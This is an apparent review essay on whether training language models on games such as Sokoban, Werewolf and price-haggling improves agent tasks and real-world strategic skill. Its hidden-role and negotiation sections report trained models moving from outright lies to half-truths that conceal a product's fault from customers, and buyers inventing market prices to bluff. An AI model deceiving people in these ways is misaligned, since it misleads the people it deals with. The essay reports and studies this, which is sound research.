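| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 21.9 | 38.3 | 18.0 |
| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |
| ALFWorld | – | 30.5 | 10.0 |
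| WebShop | 17.0 | – | 13.8 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | – |

Liu, Guan and colleagues write that training on Sokoban leads to "even stronger generalization" in SciWorld than training on ALFWorld does. Both lowered the model's SciWorld score from 18.0, Sokoban to 13.0 and ALFWorld to 10.0. The smaller drop from Sokoban is surprising because ALFWorld and SciWorld both involve picking up and using objects, while Sokoban involves pushing boxes. Surface similarity between tasks seems to be a poor guide to which training will preserve other skills.

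They suggest that good training environments give the model a lot to read and require long plans. With only four environments, it's easy to find a property that fits the ranking, so they tested the effect of more reading directly by adding irrelevant details to the Sokoban descriptions. After training on this version, the first model scored 24.8% on WebShop, compared with 15.0% after training on the original. This supports the idea that having to pick out what matters protects other skills, but the score was still well below the 34.4% from before the Sokoban training.

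The results from Meta and lmgame-Bench may be compatible. In lmgame-Bench, the model started at 7.0 in WebShop with a prompt it handled badly, so almost any practice at acting over several turns might have helped. The Meta model had already learned to use the shop, and training on another task made it lose some of that skill. If this explanation is right, Sokoban can teach a model the basics of acting as an agent but not the further skill needed to shop well. Neither study tested this directly by training the same model on Sokoban with and without the earlier shop training.

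### Feedback on every move

The training signal may matter as much as the game. *CARL* (2026) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning on Blocksworld made a model worse at ALFWorld. Training on Blocksworld with the paper's own method, which teaches models to respect the constraints in planning problems, reduced that loss and raised the WebShop score above the starting model's.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, take on the problem of the two pushes more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on Sokoban, Minesweeper and Rush Hour, a puzzle about sliding cars out of a traffic jam, and had a solving program judge every move. If $N(s)$ is the smallest number of actions needed to win from position $s$, a move earns

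$$N(s_t) - N(s_{t+1})$$

In the Sokoban position above, $N$ is 4. The first push to the right reduces it to 3 and earns +1. The second push makes the puzzle unsolvable, so $N$ becomes infinite, and the method caps the penalty at the number of moves that had remained, giving −3. The training then compresses large values so that a few severe penalties don't dominate, and adds the result to the usual reward for winning. With this reward, the model can learn that its first push was right even when it loses.

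Models trained with this signal did better at all three games than models trained on results alone, including on levels harder than any in training. Wang and colleagues also report that the skill carried over to ALFWorld and WebShop without further training. If that holds up, one reason for the losses in the Meta study could be that a reward at the end of a long puzzle is too crude to teach planning. The method needs a solver only for the training game, and a learned estimate of the distance to the goal worked nearly as well. The method also relies less on learning by play, because much of the training signal comes from a program that can already win.

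### How many steps the evidence covers

The training games and the target tasks differ in how long they last, how soon the result arrives and whether the rules stay the same. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026), a study of agent training, gives typical limits for ALFWorld and WebShop.

| Task | Most turns allowed | When the result arrives | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles in training | 1 | After the move | Fixed |
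| Sokoban in the Meta study | 50 | At the end | Fixed |
| GlyphBench games | 512 | During or after the game | Fixed within each game |
| WebShop | 15 | At the end | Fixed |
| ALFWorld | 50 | At the end | Fixed |
| SWE-bench | 50 | At the end | Fixed tests |
| A project lasting months | No set limit | Late, and open to dispute | Can change on the way |

In most of these respects, the agent tasks are closer to games than to the project. They are useful tests because a program can score them, but that also means they have a clear ending and fixed rules, as games do. Their turns aren't equivalent to turns in games, though, because one turn of Sokoban moves the player a single square, while one turn of a software task might rewrite a whole function.

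A limit on turns is also a poor measure of how far ahead a model has to think. On GlyphBench's standard games, Creus Castanyer and colleagues found that the untrained 4-billion-parameter model took 73 turns on average, while a stronger model scored much better in 24. The weaker model probably spent the extra turns wandering rather than planning.

The same caution applies to the Meta study, which reports an average length of 44 steps for Sokoban. That average counts every failure as 50 steps, and the model failed about 86% of the time. If the success rate was the same in the sample used for the average, successful attempts took only about seven steps. The same calculation gives about eight steps for WebShop and 14 for ALFWorld. These estimates are rough, especially for Sokoban, where a few more successes in the sample would double the figure. But they suggest that most of the successes came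 on tasks that took about ten steps.

Training on longer games hasn't yet produced gains on longer tasks, since training on GlyphBench's games brought no clear improvement on SWE-bench. For travel planning, which involves balancing budgets, dates and preferences, CARL tests transfer only from one travel benchmark to another. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) notes that this is typical of the field, where researchers mostly evaluate trained agents on tasks similar to the ones they practised.

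The evidence that training on games improves performance on agent tasks therefore covers only tasks of up to about 50 turns. The reported gains are in ALFWorld and WebShop, where the rules are fixed and the outcome is known within a single session.

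## What models learn from games of negotiation, persuasion and hidden roles

Long projects are often hard because the people involved keep things to themselves and react to one another's plans. Games such as Werewolf and Avalon reproduce part of this difficulty, while Sokoban and online shopping tasks don't, because boxes and products have no goals of their own. Each player has a secret role, talks freely with the others, and has to work out who is on which side from what they say and how they vote. A move can be a single sentence, and its value depends on what it leads the other players to do.

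The rules still decide who won these games. A Werewolf engine, for example, only has to count the survivors. This is unusual in training for social skills, where developers mostly have another language model judge the conversation, and the trained model can learn to get higher scores from the judge without behaving any better. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), published in November, tested whether wins alone can teach a model to play such games and whether the skill carries over to other games.

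### Three games for practice and three for testing

The games come from *SocialGym* (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), a collection of 22 multi-player games. No model is best at every game, and rankings change with the type of game and the role. He, Zhou and Sap picked six games in which a majority tries to expose a hidden minority.

| Game | Use | The hidden side's task |
|---|---|---|
| Werewolves | Training | Two werewolves kill a player each night and try to survive a vote each day |
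| Undercover | Training | Two players describe a secret word slightly different from everyone else's without standing out |
| Insider | Training | One player knows the word the group is trying to guess and must not be noticed |
| Spyfall | Testing | One player doesn't know the location the others are discussing |
| Resistance | Testing | Two spies join missions and sabotage three of them |
| Chameleon | Testing | One player gives a clue to a word it doesn't know, and can still win after being caught by naming the word |

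The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a post-trained model. It first learned to imitate winning play by GPT-5-mini, GPT-4o and Gemma-3-27B from 292 games. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it controlled one player, frozen copies of the imitation-trained model controlled its teammates, and Gemma played the other side.

Each update used 36 starting positions, and the model played each one eight times, for a total of 288 games. As in GlyphBench, training compared each attempt only with the others at the same position, so a werewolf wasn't penalized for starting in a bad one. The main result took 180 updates, or about 52,000 games.

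### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar games

In the tests, the model played every seat on its team. These are the win rates against Gemma:

| Model | Three trained games | Three held-out games |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 33.3% | 38.6% |
| With strategy advice written by GPT-5 | 41.7% | 42.8% |
| After imitation | 56.7% | 39.7% |
| After 180 updates | 81.1% | 54.4% |
| After 240 updates | 85.6% | 44.7% |
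| Second run, 180 updates | 81.4% | 38.1% |
| GPT-4o | 58.1% | 57.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.4% | 56.1% |

After reinforcement learning, a small model was better than GPT-5-mini at beating Gemma in the trained games. Its held-out score rose from 39.7% to 54.4%. Imitation hardly changed that score, so the gain came from learning by play.

But the 54.4% score comes from the best checkpoint of the better of two runs. The second run reached 51.4% after 60 updates, then fell to 38.1%, slightly below its starting score. The two runs averaged 46.3% at 180 updates. He and colleagues also trained ten copies with half as many games per update and didn't select checkpoints. After 240 updates, these copies averaged 45.8% on the held-out games, with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and all ten finished above the starting score of 39.7%. Models with 1.7 billion and 32 billion parameters gained 4 and 7 points,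 respectively. The transfer to new games therefore looks real, but about 6 points is a better estimate of the gain than the 14.7 points in the main result.

The main run's held-out success also depended on two roles. After 180 updates, the model won 52 of 60 games as the Resistance spies and 58 of 60 as the Chameleon, but only about 36% of its games in the other four held-out roles. After 240 updates, its wins fell to 27 as the spies and 40 as the Chameleon. That combined drop of 43 wins was larger than the total decline across all six roles, so the model had improved slightly in the other four.

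The mistakes were basic. The spies sabotaged 60% of their missions, down from 98%. A caught Chameleon named the secret word 37% of the time, down from 92%. In one game the Chameleon said "I need to eat some cheese" and then guessed "moo", which was its own clue. He et al. call this ordinary overfitting.

### Coordination that carried over

The next table shows results for the two sides separately and adds a second opponent, Qwen3.8-27B, which the model never played against in training. Each figure covers all six games.

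| Side and opponent | Untrained | After imitation | After 180 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority against Gemma | 26.1% | 44.4% | 61.1% |
| Majority against Qwen3.8 | 30.8% | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| Hidden side against Gemma | 45.8% | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| Hidden side against Qwen3.8 | 26.7% | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The majority side improved by about the same amount against both opponents. In the held-out games, the share of its votes that went to a hidden player rose from 47% after imitation to 64% after reinforcement learning. In Werewolves, the Seer, a villager who can check one player's role each night, announced the result more often. The villagers also all voted for the same player 64% of the time, up from 35%.

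Some of this coordination was just copying. In one game the Seer said she had checked Donald, who was a villager, and that Kathleen and Laura seemed suspicious for "pushing for Shirley to be targeted". The other three villagers repeated the accusation word for word, including Shirley, who therefore referred to herself in the third person. All four voted for Kathleen, who was a werewolf, although the Seer had evidence only about Donald.

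Copying like this could help teammates identify each other. In these tests, one model played the whole majority and a different model played the whole hidden side, so players who sounded alike were on the same team. The model may have learned partly to recognize its own copies and vote for someone else, which would work against any opponent but not when its teammates were other models. This can't be the full explanation, because a version trained by self-play, where both sides sound alike, made similar early progress. Tests with several different models on each team would show how much of the coordination remains without this cue.

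The hidden side's win rate rose by more than 22 points against Gemma but stayed at 37.5% against Qwen3.8, so its gains didn't carry over. Whether a deception works depends on the listener, so the model probably learned what would deceive Gemma.

He and colleagues also entered the models in a tournament of 17 games against nine other models. Reinforcement learning raised Qwen3-4B's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by 42 points. On the usual scale, that corresponds to winning about 56% of games against its earlier self. The gain came from hidden-role games. Two of the three model sizes also improved at bargaining, but none changed significantly in bluffing games, social-strategy games or normal-form games, where players choose simultaneously and a table gives the payoffs. So even among social games, most of the benefit was in games similar to those the models had practised.

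### Fewer false statements and more half-truths

Hidden-role games reward deception, so He and colleagues examined how the model deceived. Over 180 updates of reinforcement learning, the share of hidden players' speeches that stated a fact they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8% of speeches, measured from the end of imitation training, while the share that accused a player they knew to be innocent rose from 22% to 34%. False accusations are safer because they are harder to disprove from the record of the game than false statements of fact.

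They then tested the model outside the games on *AI-LieDar* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2024), a set of conversations designed so that honesty conflicts with the model's goal. In a typical one, the model has to sell a product with a fault the customer doesn't know about. A reply is truthful if it reveals everything relevant, a partial lie if it conceals the fault or evades the question, and a falsification if it contradicts what the model knows.

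| Model | Truthful | Partial lie | Falsification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 15.5% | 22.4% | 62.1% |
| After imitation | 26.2% | 27.2% | 46.6% |
| After 180 updates | 20.8% | 39.1% | 40.1% |
| After 240 updates | 23.9% | 45.3% | 30.8% |

Between imitation and the end of reinforcement learning, outright falsehoods fell from 47% to 31% of conversations and partial lies rose from 27% to 45%. The share of truthful conversations didn't change significantly, so the model deceived the customer about as often as before, but more by leaving things out. Some customers might catch a half-truth by asking a second question, but others might find it harder to recognize as a lie, so whether this is an improvement depends on the customer.

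The headline figures come from the overtrained checkpoint. At the main checkpoint, falsehoods fell by 6.5 points, less than half as much, though partial lies had already risen by 12 points. About half of the total fall in falsification, from 62% to 47%, happened during imitation, before the model had learned anything from winning.

He and colleagues think the model picked up a preference in the games for deception that is hard to refute, and carried it into the conversations. The two behaviours aren't quite the same, though, because falsely accusing an innocent player means saying something untrue, while a partial lie means leaving something out. A simpler explanation is that the model became less forthcoming. After reinforcement learning it took no action on about 4% of its turns, compared with 0.1% after imitation, and a model that says less will state fewer falsehoods and leave more out.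 Training a copy only on the majority side, where lying rarely helps, would test whether practice at deception is the cause.

The test also doesn't measure how honest the model is in general. Su and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke lying and say these don't represent ordinary conversations. Their automatic judge agreed with the majority of human raters 85% of the time, but He and colleagues used a different model as judge, so the figures He and colleagues report are useful mainly for comparing versions of the same model.

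### One seat, a whole team or both sides

SPIRAL's results favoured self-play over fixed opponents, and MARSHAL's suggested the same, but He et al. found the reverse. Their self-play version, which controlled both teams, matched the single-seat version at first, scoring 68.6% on the trained games after 40 updates. Around update 90 it collapsed, writing until it hit the length limit, and restarting it didn't help. All 12 single-seat runs finished without collapsing.

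The clearest advantage of single-seat training is its stability. Before the collapse, self-play scored 42.8% on the held-out games, about the same as the 43.0% that the ten smaller single-seat runs averaged at update 60. A version that controlled a whole team against Gemma levelled off near 47%, about what a typical single-seat run achieved. He et al. conclude that single-seat training generalizes best, but this conclusion rests on the main run's unusually high score of 54.4%.

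The disagreement with SPIRAL may be smaller than it looks, because self-play's advantage there was on tests of mathematics and general reasoning, which He and colleagues didn't run. In SPIRAL, the copy of the model that trained against Gemini instead of itself still learned to win most of its games.

### Whether a win is enough to learn from

In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) argue that wins and losses are a poor training signal, because a villager who names the right werewolf but loses the vote gets the same result as one who defended the werewolf all day. They trained one player at a time in six hidden-role games, with a reward of 1 if its side won and 0 otherwise. In Werewolf, the average reward rose to about 0.88 but ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it rose from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only about 0.25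 over the run. Training went best in Secret Hitler, where the average reward ended near 0.63.

Of the four Avalon roles that Zhang and colleagues trained separately, only the Assassin improved clearly and steadily. The Assassin plays for the evil side, which can still win after losing the missions if the Assassin correctly identifies Merlin, a player on the good side. In training, the Assassin learned to give short, agreeable replies until the final guess. This fits Pang and Wang's explanation of their string puzzle results, which is that rewarding only the final result can teach a method if the method makes enough difference to the result.

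Zhang and colleagues then rewarded the separate skills. Leaving out small penalties for invalid answers and leaked secrets, the reward was

$$R = \lambda_1 R_{\text{read}} + \lambda_2 R_{\text{influence}} + \lambda_3 R_{\text{events}}$$

The first term measures how well the model identifies the hidden roles, and the second measures whether other players' votes move in the direction it intended. The third scores events such as voting out a werewolf, and the weights $\lambda$ set each term's importance. The game engine stores the roles and records the votes, so the reward is still verifiable. With one model playing the whole good side in nine-player Werewolf, the win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%. Zhang and colleagues stress that winning wasn't part of the reward, but the good side wins by voting out werewolves, so the reward is still closely tied to winning.

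The trained model also won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine other models. Zhang and colleagues give no scores for the untrained model against the same nine, so it's unclear how much of that success came from training.

Models learned to persuade less reliably than they learned to identify other players' roles. In one task, the model played a Minion, who knows which player is the werewolf and tries to direct votes toward someone else. Training raised the success rate by 28.7 percentage points for a DeepSeek model but by only 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. Persuasion can also hurt the speaker's own side if the speaker is wrong. Prompting an untrained Qwen3-4B on the good side to plan how to influence others lowered its win rate in Werewolf from 21% to 12%. When it was also prompted to track who was likely to be a werewolf, its win rate rose to 34%.

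He and colleagues found that wins can be enough in some conditions. Their model first imitated good players, and training then compared repeated attempts at the same position, which removes much of the luck. They also measured progress on a fixed set of games. Zhang and colleagues' curves, by contrast, come from the training games themselves, in which the model changes roles, so some of the instability may be noise. Nobody has yet varied these conditions one at a time.

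### Bargaining

Negotiation also involves private information and free conversation, but without secret teams. Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, trained copies of the same Qwen3-4B-Instruct model in six settings with a method called SocialRL. The only reward was the value of the final deal. A buyer on Craigslist, for example, earned

$$r = \frac{p_{\text{list}} - p_{\text{deal}}}{p_{\text{list}} - p_{\text{target}}}$$

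with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. In one case the listed price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained model opened at $209, gave way and paid $275, earning nothing. The trained model opened at $150, refused an offer of $250 and paid $190, earning the full reward.

Hua and colleagues tested every copy in all six settings. Deal-or-No-Deal and CaSiNo are about dividing items, Craigslist and Marketplace are about price, Job Interview covers five terms of a contract, and Calendar is about choosing a meeting time. These are the scores for the untrained model and four of the copies:

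| Trained on | Deal-or-No-Deal | CaSiNo | Craigslist | Job Interview | Calendar | Marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.583 | 0.476 | 0.318 | 0.479 | 0.301 | 0.174 |
| Craigslist | 0.564 | 0.494 | 0.583 | 0.447 | 0.266 | 0.491 |
| Marketplace | 0.558 | 0.464 | 0.502 | 0.371 | 0.268 | 0.838 |
| Job Interview | 0.610 | 0.511 | 0.328 | 0.594 | 0.373 | 0.161 |
| Calendar | 0.607 | 0.474 | 0.167 | 0.311 | 0.540 | 0.172 |

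The bargaining skills that models learned were mostly specific to one kind of bargain. Training on either price game, Craigslist or Marketplace, greatly improved the score on the other but lowered scores on the remaining four games, by an average of 0.017 for Craigslist and 0.045 for Marketplace. Training on Job Interview was the most broadly useful, perhaps because the game requires trading one term against another, but it raised the other scores only slightly. Training on Calendar roughly halved the Craigslist score.

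Even the large gain between the price games came mostly from imitating example negotiations, not from learning by play. The Craigslist copy had this imitation training before its reinforcement learning. A model with only the imitation training already scored 0.444 on Marketplace, so reinforcement learning seems to have added about 0.05 of the 0.32 gain.

Imitation also taught the buyer to hide its target price and to bluff. The share of its Craigslist messages that revealed the target fell from 52.7% to 1.0%, which is ordinary prudence in a negotiation. But the share that referred to market prices rose from 3.7% to 29.6%. The buyer had no market information, so it made some of these references up. The later reward depended only on the deal and gave the model no reason to stop bluffing. In the hidden-role study, imitation had made outright falsehoods less common, so its effect on honesty evidently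 depends on the examples.

Among the models that Hua and colleagues trained by imitation, those that better predicted the other side's next action got better deals, while skill at inferring the other side's preferences made little difference. Training on examples that included explicit guesses about the other side raised the average score across four settings to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for training on examples with actions alone. Instructing the untrained model to make such guesses lowered its score from 0.454 to 0.353. These results are evidence that models can be trained to predict an opponent, although these models learned from GPT-5.2's examples rather than from play.

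### Social games and general ability

If hidden-role games are especially good training for reasoning about people, they should help with questions about people more than tic-tac-toe does. Lyu, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran a small test of this in *GIFT*, training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics, tic-tac-toe, matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma, and Who's the Spy, which is closely related to Undercover. The average in this table covers two tests of academic knowledge, a sentence-writing test, and SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations.

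| Training | Average of four tests | SocialIQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4 | 75.4 |
| Mathematics | 52.5 | 75.9 |
| Who's the Spy | 54.0 | 74.9 |
| Matrix games | 55.0 | 76.2 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 56.3 | 76.4 |
| Mathematics and all three games | 57.4 | 75.6 |

Training on Who's the Spy helped less than training on either of the other two games, and it was the only kind of training after which the SocialIQA score fell. The differences are small enough to be due to chance, but they don't support the idea that social games have a special benefit.

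The last row uses Lyu and colleagues' method, which updates the model on one subject at a time instead of mixing them. They report in their introduction that adding games raised the average from 42.00 with mathematics alone to 57.39. But the mathematics-trained model's four scores average 52.5, so the improvement is about 5 points, not 15.

A smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved from 27.6 to 60.7 on SocialIQA after training on Who's the Spy, but most of the gain probably came from learning to give a usable answer. Its starting score was below the 33 expected from guessing among three answers. The score also rose more when the model trained instead on tic-tac-toe (to 64.1) or mathematics (to 65.9), neither of which involves conversation.

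## The argument that strategic competence can be acquired indirectly through games

Training on social games has so far produced small gains, mostly in similar games. It still bears on the larger question of whether AI systems could become good strategists without much practice at real strategy. Strategic competence is skill at pursuing a goal over many steps while anticipating how other agents will respond.

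### Why real strategy is hard to practise

A company that enters a new market may wait years to find out whether it was a good idea. Even then, people may disagree about whether to credit the plan or the economy, and the company can't go back and try a different plan. So we might expect AI to learn strategy more slowly than mathematics or coding, where a program can check an answer in seconds.

*Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, an essay from February 2026, comes closest to stating this view. It says that high-level strategy, like philosophy, has "sparse or absent feedback from reality" and depends on human evaluations. But it suggests that strategy may be much easier to train than philosophy, partly because high-level strategy is continuous with low- and mid-level strategy, which are easier to train.

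Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives a more general version, in which the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. A task is easy to train on if everyone agrees on what a good solution is, checking takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks quality, and solutions can be ranked. Real-world strategy meets all five of these conditions poorly.

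Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) puts numbers on the problem. When a model learns to predict text, each token gives it about 3 bits of new information for most of training. A task that ends in success or failure gives at most one bit, however long it takes. If the chance of success is $p$, the expected information is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

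which is 1 bit when $p$ is 50%, 0.47 bits at 10% and 0.08 bits at 1%. A task that takes a million tokens therefore offers roughly a millionth as much information per token as predicting text. The essay quotes Steve Newman on training models for work that lasts a month: "One bit of learning per month is a slow way to make progress."

Waiting is also a problem because reinforcement learning works in rounds, and each round normally uses results from the latest version of the model. The Werewolf-playing model trained by He and colleagues needed 180 rounds of 288 games. If each game had taken a year, training would still have taken 180 years, even with all 288 games in each round played at once. Reusing old results would shorten the training, but it would still take too long to be practical.

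Long tasks are harder to learn from, even when the time they take is not a problem. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes experiments with tasks that required the same decisions and reasoning and differed only in the number of actions. Greater length alone made training unstable, because it was hard to find successful sequences of actions and to determine which actions had led to success.

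The one-bit limit applies only to pass-or-fail rewards, and scoring partial success can convey more information. One bit about whether a plan worked may also be more useful than many bits about the wording of a web comment. The Oxford Martin essay accepts both points.

Late, scarce and ambiguous feedback are also different problems. A comment on *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* separates tasks that take a lot of time or other resources to verify from those that are hard to verify for other reasons, and predicts that AI will automate the first group much sooner. A forecast about next year belongs to the first group because anyone willing to wait can check it, whereas people may still disagree about whether a peace treaty was a good one fifty years after it was signed.

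### The reply from games

Games seem to offer a way round the shortage. The argument has five steps:

1. Games give fast and certain feedback on strategy.
2. Models trained on games become better strategists in those games.
3. The skill carries over to unfamiliar games.
4. It also carries over to long, open-ended situations with real people and unclear goals.
5. So scarce real-world feedback need not delay strategic competence much.

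The first step is mostly right. A game engine can determine the winner in a fraction of a second, and the supply of games is practically unlimited. *GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates two-player betting games. In one game, each player holds three cards from a deck of eight and can look at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. The program generated 12,351 candidates and kept 2,000 that passed checks, such as whether either seat had too large an advantage.

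But games of chance fail one of Wei's conditions. A player can bet well and still lose to a better card, so the result is certain but doesn't reliably show how good the strategy was. Shadarevian and colleagues reduced the problem by having two models play each deal twice, swapping seats, so that both had the same luck. They collected over 40,000 matches between 12 models and still couldn't tell which of the top four was best. Playing more matches can easily fix this in a game, but a company can't enter the same market thousands of times to test its strategy.

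The second step also has good support, since the Werewolf model's win rate in its training games rose from 57% to 81%. It is less clear whether winning more makes a model a better strategist, because Nagar and Tan's tic-tac-toe model improved greatly but showed little sign of general strategic ideas.

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, studied what information about a game models encode and how well they use it. They tested three open models without special game training, including Llama 3.1 70B. In one game, a version of Kuhn poker expanded to three players and 20 cards, they trained a simple classifier to predict an opponent's card from the model's internal activity, and also asked the model directly. In four of the study's five tests, the classifier was more accurate than the model's own answer. The models also made poor use of the information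 the classifiers found, since acting optimally on it would have earned more in about 95% of games.

This could explain why game training works so quickly. If a model has useful information but doesn't act on it, rewarding wins should lead it to use that information, which would be elicitation. However, Sobotka and colleagues trained their classifiers on the right answers, so the classifiers may have detected information the model can't use. At least one of the games also required the model to reply with only a single letter, so it couldn't reason in writing.

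### From familiar games to unfamiliar ones

The third step has some support, but the effects are modest. The Werewolf model and those from related runs gained about 6 points on hidden-role games they hadn't practised, and SPIRAL's model beat an ordinary post-trained model by about the same margin on new games. The skill can also be narrow. Hua and colleagues' negotiation models became slightly worse at other kinds of bargaining after practising haggling over prices. In a study by Sarangi and Salam, cited by He and colleagues, small models learned to answer questions about what other people believe, but failed when the structure of the questions changed.

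Supporters can reply that these models practised very few games. DeepMind's XLand agents played around 700,000 different games and could handle new ones without further training, and GameSmith's results improved as the number of game families rose from four to 23. A generator like the one in GENSTRAT could supply thousands of strategy games with private information and several stages, although Shadarevian and colleagues used it only for testing. The reply is reasonable, because more variety would probably improve transfer between games. The third step therefore looks likely to hold for a developer who trains a model on many varied games.

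### A negotiation that lasts a year

A model that could play any new game well would still have practised only on tasks where someone else had defined winning. Games give clear feedback because they leave out the ambiguity. This makes the fourth step much harder to accept than the third, as a hypothetical case shows.

Suppose a city asks a model to negotiate an agreement with two neighbouring towns to build a shared water treatment plant. In March, an election removes the mayor who had informally agreed to pay a third of the cost. In June, a new law limits how much towns can borrow. In September, another town asks to join. The city council, which had wanted the cheapest possible water, begins to care as much about local jobs.

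Some skills from games would help. Hua and colleagues' trained buyers kept their target price to themselves and turned down poor offers, which is useful in almost any negotiation. A model that had played hidden-role games might notice that the new mayor's public statements don't match what she says in meetings. Estimating whether a better offer is likely would help a model decide when to settle.

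Other habits would do harm. The trained buyers also bluffed about market prices, without penalty because they never met the same seller again. If the model invented a construction cost in April, one of the towns' accountants could find out within a week, with eight months of talks left. A related result comes from the Werewolf study, where a language-model judge rated the trained players against nine other models. Their scores for achieving goals rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points, but their scores for believability fell by 0.8 to 1.6. Much of that fall came from players copying each other's speeches, according to the judge's comments and the game records. No people took part in those games, so nobody knows how a human would have reacted.

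After the June law, the model would have to notice that its plan had become impossible and think of an alternative that isn't on any list, such as having a private company own the plant and lease it to the towns. Games rarely require this; in GENSTRAT, for example, the model receives a list of legal actions at every turn. When the council starts to care about jobs, no rule sets how many jobs are worth a higher water bill. The model could ask, which makes this easier in real life than in a game, but it would first have to realise that the goal had changed.

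Sobotka and colleagues found that models' internal estimates became less consistent as play went on, even though the record of the game was short. They warn that brief tests can hide failures that appear late. In long negotiations, a model might handle the first month well but still be acting in October on its conclusions about a mayor who lost an election in March.

A defender of the fourth step could object that a year-long negotiation might consist of forty meetings rather than one move with a single result. After each meeting, the other side accepts something, refuses something or gets angry. A model could learn to handle single meetings in short games and then handle a series of them. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some encouragement, since shortening the tasks stabilised training and was associated with better generalization.

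A tactic that succeeds in one meeting can fail overall. Forcing a town to concede in April might make it walk out in September, but a short game would reward the player for the concession. Designers could build longer games in which players meet repeatedly and remember how others treated them, so this objection applies more to the games researchers have used so far than to games in general.

Some evidence from people suggests that artificial practice partners can substitute for human ones. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used the uneven spread of early chess computers to show that players who could train with them improved. But the computers didn't make characteristically human mistakes, so players couldn't learn from those. The players also practised and competed at the same game, whereas the water negotiation changes both the task and the opponent.

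### Whether better strategy would help much

Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, raise a different doubt. They accept for the sake of argument that AI could make plans covering several years, but claim that greater skill would bring little advantage because large systems of interacting people are chaotic. Beyond some point in the future, a brilliant forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb, so an elaborate plan that depends on many moves and countermoves fails. They expect AI to have a greater advantage in work that can be judged on its own merits, such as software or a bridge design.

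Barak and Edelman cite Swedish army entrance tests as evidence that jobs with long horizons depend less on cognitive ability. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, compared with 1.2 for doctors, although the executives earned three times as much. But pay and selection reflect many things besides the benefit of skill. Executives' scores also rise with the size of the firm, from 0.4 in the smallest group to 0.85 in the largest, which suggests that cognitive ability matters to some extent.

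If Barak and Edelman are right that useful strategic skill has a low ceiling, human-level competence would be easier to reach, including through games, because there would be less to learn. Going beyond that level would also matter less. Their argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI strategists will dominate people than to expect them to be slow to catch up.

### How much delay would remain

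The fifth step can hold even if transfer is imperfect. People also get little feedback on strategy. Few generals fight more than a handful of campaigns, and most learn from exercises, history and other people's experience before they start. A language model has read much of that history. If it learned from games how to use this knowledge well, it might need only a few real cases to correct its bad habits.

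Partial transfer may not save much time, though. Suppose that learning to negotiate agreements like the one over the water plant would take ten years of real practice. If games could replace 30% of that practice, seven years would remain, and if they could replace 90%, one year would. Whether partial transfer saves much time depends almost entirely on this fraction, and no experiment has measured it for anything resembling the water negotiation.

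Developers can also make real feedback less scarce. Many strategic recommendations include predictions that can be checked within a few months, and an assistant could ask its user six weeks later what had worked. Collecting thousands of these answers at once would also partly make up for the delay, but developers would still have to decide what to do when people disagree about whether the outcome was good.

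### Strategic skill from mathematics, code and general training

Training on games may not be necessary for strategic competence. According to one reply to the February essay, strategic competence will largely improve along with general ability. On that view, a model trained mainly on mathematics, code and ordinary text could become a better strategist as a side effect.

Huan and colleagues tested part of this argument. They compared more than 20 published models and found that gains in mathematics tended to carry over to other subjects in models trained by reinforcement learning, while models trained by imitation often lost other abilities. Published models differ in many ways, so the researchers then trained copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on the same mathematics problems. One copy was trained to imitate solutions by Qwen3-32B that had reached correct answers. Another was trained by reinforcement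 learning, with a reward for correct answers.

| Test | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Agent planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Medical questions (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Four tests that need little reasoning | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

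Reinforcement learning did better than imitation almost everywhere. Huan and colleagues also found that it changed the model's internal activity and choice of words less, which may be why it preserved other abilities. Some of the losses from imitation probably reflect the form of the answers. The imitation-trained model scored 1.7% on CoQA, a set of simple questions about a passage, and a loss of reading ability can't explain a score that low.

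Planning is the exception, with imitation 3 points ahead. The study is therefore good evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics protects and improves other skills, but not that it teaches planning better than imitation does. The starting model's planning score was also probably too low, which would inflate both gains. Huan and colleagues report an average of 60.0 for the reinforcement-learning copy on planning, science, coding and medicine, but the four scores in the table average 51.0.

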